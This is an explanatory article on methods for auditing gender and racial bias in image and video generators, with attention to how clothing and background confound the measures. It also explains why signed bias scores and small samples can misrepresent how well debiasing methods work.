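POSE doesn't vary race, so it provides little evidence about racial bias. An auditor could build similar pairs using existing templates that name a race. For each occupation, *BiasConnect* (2025) lists prompts that name one of six ethnic groups, such as "white" or "south asian", and separate prompts for formal and informal clothes.

Mentioning race in a prompt can change the objects in a picture even when nobody is in it. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five generators with prompts for products such as cars and teddy bears, with no people, and added phrases such as "for Black people". The generators consistently made chocolate-brown teddy bears for Black people and beige backpacks for white people.

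Choi and colleagues also measured how much each phrase changed the products' features compared with the neutral prompt, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). The average was 0.234 for white people, 0.269 for Asian people, 0.284 for Black people and 0.291 for Latinx people. With only 20 images per prompt, two batches from the same prompt would differ somewhat, so the small gaps between groups should be interpreted with caution. The prompt "a backpack for Black people" also describes a product aimed at a group, rather than a Black person with a backpack.

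Asking for neutral surroundings can limit unintended changes to clothing and background. The ethnicity prompts in *MiSCHiEF* (2026), a benchmark of closely matched images and captions, require clothes and a background that are "completely neutral and generic". The auditor still has to check whether the generator produces the same kind of clothing for every group when the prompt asks for neutral clothing.

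*GeoBiaset* used an editing model to insert people of seven races into 329 real photographs, then measured what the edits changed by testing whether programs could still tell where each photograph was taken. Some prompts asked for clothes associated with the person's race, and others didn't mention clothes. When the prompt didn't mention clothes, the model could still add race-associated ones, so these images were not matched for clothing either.

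For one program, GeoCLIP, the researchers separated the effect of the inserted person from the effect of other changes to the picture by blacking out the person and the same area in the original photograph. In a separate test, they blurred only the face.

| Version of the photograph | Located within 2,500 km | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | |
| Original with a person-shaped patch | 73.4% | −8.5 points (scenery hidden) |
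| Edited photograph with the person blacked out | 72.7% | −0.7 points |
| Edited photograph with the face blurred | 63.7% | −9.0 points (clothes, body and other cues) |
| Edited photograph | 55.3% | −8.4 points (face) |

The editing model visibly altered the background, but this seems to have had little effect on accuracy. The estimate depends on the patch, since grey patches gave a loss of 1.9 points instead of 0.7. More than half of the visible person's effect came from something other than the face, so blurring or swapping faces would have missed that part.

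The total loss of 26.6 points comes from comparing photographs with and without a person. Any large figure in the foreground might distract the program, so this loss doesn't measure racial bias. To isolate the effect of race, an auditor has to compare people of different races in the same scene. Adding race-associated clothes lowered accuracy by a further 15.5 points for Black people and 1.6 for white people. This is better evidence that the program's response to clothing depends on the group, but the clothes also differed between groups, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the clothes from the effect of the wearer's race.

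Auditors of image generators can also use the patch test. If two edited portraits get different association scores, the auditor can black out the same person-shaped area in both and recalculate the scores. Any difference that remains comes from the background.

Chen and colleagues edited only the faces in images, and vision-language models' judgements still changed. Editing only the face avoids most of the confounding from clothing, so it is a good way to test models that judge images. But it can't show whether a generator gives a Black engineer and a white engineer different clothes, tools or surroundings, because those stay the same in the edited images.

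### Pairs of videos

Researchers have specified gender and race in video prompts, but mostly to study who appears in the videos. For 16 occupations, *FAIRT2V* (2026) generated 100 videos from a neutral prompt, 100 that requested a woman and 100 that requested a man. It compared the proportions of men and women, not what they were doing. Cai and colleagues kept the event the same, such as baking cookies in a cosy kitchen, and varied the person's gender and ethnicity. They too measured the person's apparent identity.

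Sun and colleagues generated their Sora videos one at a time and don't describe matching the seeds. An auditor who can't control the seed can still compare a batch of videos of men with a batch of videos of women, but small batches give imprecise results. If the person performs the task in 70% of 30 videos of men and 30% of 30 videos of women, the 40-point gap has a margin of error of about 23 points.

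With an open-source video generator, the auditor can fix the seed and change one word, as with images. The two clips may differ in movement and camera angle as well as layout. Suppose a male chef cooks for all five seconds of his clip, while a female chef smiles at the camera for three seconds and then cooks for two. A frame from the last second would miss this difference, and so would a yes-or-no question about whether the chef cooks. The auditor should therefore measure the share of each clip that the person spends on the task, here 100% for the man and 40% for the woman, and count each pair once.

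## Comparing models and debiasing methods, and what to report

Auditors often compare bias scores to decide, for example, which generator to use or whether a debiasing method worked. If clothing affects the score, a method can improve it without changing the gender or race of the people shown.

Suppose a man's face adds 0.03 to a video's score and a woman's subtracts 0.03, while dark clothes add 0.02 and pale clothes subtract 0.02. These invented results are for 30 doctor videos before debiasing and 30 after each of three methods:

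| | Men | Dark clothes | From faces | From clothes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | +0.024 | +0.020 | +0.044 |
| Method A | 7 of 30 | 30 of 30 | −0.016 | +0.020 | +0.004 |
| Method B | 27 of 30 | 0 of 30 | +0.024 | −0.020 | +0.004 |
| Method C | 15 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 0 | +0.004 | +0.004 |

All three methods cut the score by 91%. Method A shifted the images from a large majority of men to a large majority of women, Method B changed only the clothes, and only Method C produced an even split of men and women. If the last three rows were different generators, they would rank as equally fair on this score.

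### Asking Sora not to stereotype

Sun and colleagues tried to debias Sora by adding a sentence that other researchers had written for language models: "Please ensure that your response is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." A second version replaced "response" with "output". They then repeated the uncontrolled association test on all 17 occupations and seven awards.

The scores generally shifted towards women and Black people. For jobs associated with men or White people, they fell to between −0.2 and 0.2, which Sun and colleagues treat as neutral. The scores for nurses and elementary school teachers, which already leaned towards women, moved further from zero. Janitors and postal workers went from leaning towards European Americans to leaning towards African Americans, and Sun and colleagues count both as cases where the prompts made bias worse. However, a score that crosses zero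 can still end up closer to it, as in a change from +0.3 to −0.1.

A score in the neutral range doesn't show that debiasing worked. Videos of doctors scored close to zero before any debiasing, even though nearly all the doctors were men. The score for another job could fall to the same level while nearly everyone in the videos was still a man.

The result for nurses is also ambiguous. If Sora's videos already showed almost every nurse as a woman, as the output of several image generators does, the extra sentence could have added few more. The nurses' clothes may have become more like those of the comparison women. The videos may also have become more like one another, which can increase the effect size on its own.

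Some of the changes may be due to chance. The gender score for the Nobel Peace Prize moved from −0.10 to −0.23 with one sentence and −0.26 with the other. With 30 videos in each set, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 0.5. Only the "output" version significantly reduced the race scores for awards, but that doesn't prove it worked better than the "response" version.

The matched comparison had raised the doctors' score to above 0.8, but Sun and colleagues did not repeat it on the debiased videos or report separate human counts for those videos. It is therefore unclear how much the sentences changed the people, their clothes or the variety of the videos. The simplest check would be to count the people before and after debiasing.

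The auditor could then run two matched comparisons. The first uses the same images of male and female doctors as the reference before and after debiasing, so the standard of comparison stays fixed. The second uses new comparison images generated with the debiasing sentence in their prompts, which would cancel any change in dress that the sentence causes for everyone. If the two comparisons disagree, the sentence has probably changed more than the doctors' gender.

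### When opposite differences cancel

Chakraborty and colleagues tested debiasing methods for prompts that name a gender. With such prompts, a method should keep the requested person but remove unrequested differences in how men and women appear. The team used 1,000 new pairs per generator and two measures of posture, gaze, activity, framing and objects.

The first measure, the structural score, is the effect size from their audit, based on resemblance to the generator's images of women. It gives more weight to features that more strongly distinguish men from women in other jobs. Differences in the stereotypical direction raise the score, and reversed differences lower it.

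The second measure ignores the direction of the role-specific gaps (those beyond the gaps in plain portraits). It divides the sum of their absolute sizes after debiasing by the same sum before debiasing.

An example with two equally weighted features shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose men hold tools more often and women pose more often, and neither gap exists in plain portraits. Positive numbers follow the stereotype:

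| | Tool gap | Posing gap | Sum with signs | Sum without signs | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +30 points | +30 points | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Method D | −40 points | +40 points | 0 | 80 | 133% |
| Method E | +10 points | +10 points | 20 | 20 | 33% |

Method D gets a perfect score of zero on the signed measure, but women now hold tools, and still pose, 40 percentage points more often than men. Method E leaves much smaller differences but has a worse signed score.

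Fair Diffusion, which steers images away from concepts the user supplies, had a similar result. Chakraborty and colleagues supplied features that their audit had found to differ between men and women. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, Fair Diffusion lowered the structural score from 0.42 to 0.02, the lowest of any method, but the role-specific gap grew to 129% of its original size, as mentioned earlier. In one pair of janitors, the woman now mopped while the man stood. The number of statistically significant structural gaps rose from 51 to 189. Letting gaps in opposite directions cancel, the remaining total was −4% of the original.

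Chakraborty and colleagues' own method averages the generator's predictions for the "man" and "woman" prompts during the early steps, when the layout forms, and then follows only the requested prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the averaging covers the first 10 of 28 steps. Across four generators, this method removed 58% to 72% of the role-specific gap and kept the requested gender in at least 95% of images. Adding an instruction to the prompt, much as Sun and colleagues did, removed only 14% to 18% of the gap.

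The measure without signs also has a weakness, because random differences never cancel. Suppose a feature appears in only one image in 40% of pairs, as often the man's as the woman's. With 50 pairs, chance alone would still produce an average gap of about 7 points in one direction or the other. Chakraborty and colleagues tested for this by randomly swapping which image in each pair counted as the woman's. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the 38% of the gap that remained after averaging was no larger than chance could explain. In the other generators, the remainder was 11 to 20 points above the typical chance result. The method may therefore have removed more of the real gap than the percentages suggest.

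Averaging reduced the score for expression, clothing and grooming by only 13% to 28%, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to these features forming later in generation. This score is signed, so it is more fairly compared with the structural score, which fell by 79% to 97%, than with the 58% to 72%. Differences in clothing and grooming could also be cancelling each other out.

An auditor who reported only the combined score would miss how differently individual features changed. The gap in formal and casual clothing shrank by 49% to 91%, but pairs in which only the woman wore jewellery became more common in every generator, by 1 to 5 percentage points.

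The method narrowed the gap both by showing women at work more often and by showing men at work 2.2 to 5.8 points less often. It also changed perceived skin tone in about half of the pairs, so anyone who uses it to reduce gender differences should check perceived race before and after.

### Video studies that count people

Two studies of debiasing and training in video generators counted people instead of comparing embeddings, so clothing could distort their measurements only by affecting how those people were labeled.

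*FAIRT2V* tested a method that shifts a prompt's numerical encoding to a more neutral position between its "male" and "female" versions. The researchers generated 60 videos for each of four jobs with the open-source generator Open-Sora, using prompts such as "A doctor is working". They used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the split between men and women was from 50–50. An even split scores 0 and a set with only one gender scores 0.216.

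Based on human labels, the score for doctors fell from 0.153 to 0.017, or from about 96% of one gender to about 68%. The score is the same whichever gender is in the majority, so 0.017 could mean 68% men or 68% women. An auditor would need the counts to tell whether the method had overshot and reversed the majority.

For teachers, who were already fairly balanced, the automatic score rose from 0.007 to 0.021, or from about 62% to 70% of one gender, although the paper says its method avoids increasing bias in balanced cases. The human score fell slightly, from 0.009 to 0.007. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points, so there is no clear evidence of a change in either direction.

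*FAIRT2V* doesn't name clothes in its prompts, measure them in the videos or report labelling errors by outfit. Before debiasing, about 96% of the doctors were of one gender according to the human labels and about 91% according to the automatic labels, so the choice of labeller affects the measured bias. The results are good evidence that the method changed who appeared as doctors, but they don't show whether it also changed the doctors' clothing.

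Cai and colleagues studied preference tuning, which trains a video generator to produce results that a reward model rates highly. The reward model learns from people's choices between images. Cai and colleagues' gender score is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total, so a score of 0.80 means 90% men. For ethnicity, they say they subtract one-seventh from each group's share because they use seven groups.

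The ethnicity scores can't come from that formula. Subtracting one-seventh could never give a score below −0.14, but some published scores are as low as −0.43. The figures instead fit a baseline of one divided by the number of groups that appeared in a model's videos. The shares of White people in this table follow from that reading, with 42 activities and 10 videos of each:

| Video model | Gender score | Share of men | Score for White people | Videos showing White people |
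|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.80 | 90% | 0.64 | 374 of 420 (89%) |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 0.91 | 96% | 0.37 | 364 of 420 (87%) |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 61% | 0.43 | 390 of 420 (93%) |
| Tuned with PickScore | 0.37 | 69% | 0.68 | 371 of 420 (88%) |

After tuning with HPSv2.1, White people's share of the videos rose, but their overrepresentation score fell from 0.64 to 0.43. The score improved partly because the model left out two of the four groups that had appeared before tuning, which raised the baseline from 25% to 50%. Cai and colleagues' separate diversity index did show the decline in diversity, falling from 0.143 to 0.098.

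Cai and colleagues used the same description of the activity and setting for every group, but they didn't control clothing. This matters more for their tests of the reward models, which compared ratings of images generated from prompts naming a man or a woman. The men and women in those images may have worn different clothes, so differences in the ratings may be due to clothing as well as, or instead of, gender.

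The same problem affects an experiment that tuned a video generator with a reward model trained to prefer images of women. Tuning lowered the generator's share of men from 90% to 65%, but the generator may have learned to produce women's clothes as well as women's faces. Labelling cropped faces from before and after tuning would show how much of the change remains without the clothes.

### A reporting table for the doctor audit

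Smith and colleagues want anyone who claims a generator is fair to set the criteria in advance, including a target and an acceptable distance from it, and to report the uncertainty in the result. Suppose an auditor will accept 45% to 55% men. Even 15 men in 30 videos would not establish that the generator passes, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 67%. Showing that the true share is between 45% and 55% would take nearly 400 videos, even if exactly half showed men.

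Smith and colleagues also want tests of debiasing methods to cover image quality, how closely images follow the prompt, performance on new concepts, and side effects. An auditor comparing generators or debiasing methods should fill in the table below for each version, using the same prompts and labelling procedure. The entries use Sun and colleagues' results for doctors, with missing information marked.

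| Item | Entry for Sora's doctors | Reason to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Share of people perceived as men for "a doctor". No target stated; possible targets are 50% and the workforce figure of 63.3% | The same share can be close to one target and far from another |
| Prompts | "A video of the face of a doctor on a gray background"; 30 five-second videos | The wording can change both the people and their clothes |
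| Comparison sets | Plain videos of men and women, then videos of male and female doctors. Clothes in each set not reported | A coat can cancel the gender signal only if the comparison men and women differ in dress |
| Labeller errors by clothing | Raters saw men in more than 27 of 30 videos. Error rates for coats, scrubs and masks not measured | Unequal errors can create a false difference between jobs or generators |
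| Score without control | d = −0.04. Raw mean and standard deviation not reported | This score shows what the original test would have led a reader to conclude |
| Score with control | d above 0.8 (p < 0.01). Exact score, raw mean and standard deviation not reported | The raw figures would show whether the association grew or the spread shrank |
| Feature sensitivity | Not tested. Recolour the coats and report the signed change in the score | This would test the clothing explanation directly |
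| Uncertainty intervals | Not reported. Roughly ±0.36 for the first d; 79% to 98% men if the count was 28 of 30 | Small sets can make chance differences look like the effect of a method |
| Controls chosen before seeing results | The grey background was part of the main design. The matched comparison came after low scores for three jobs | Adding controls only where a result looks wrong can favour the expected answer |
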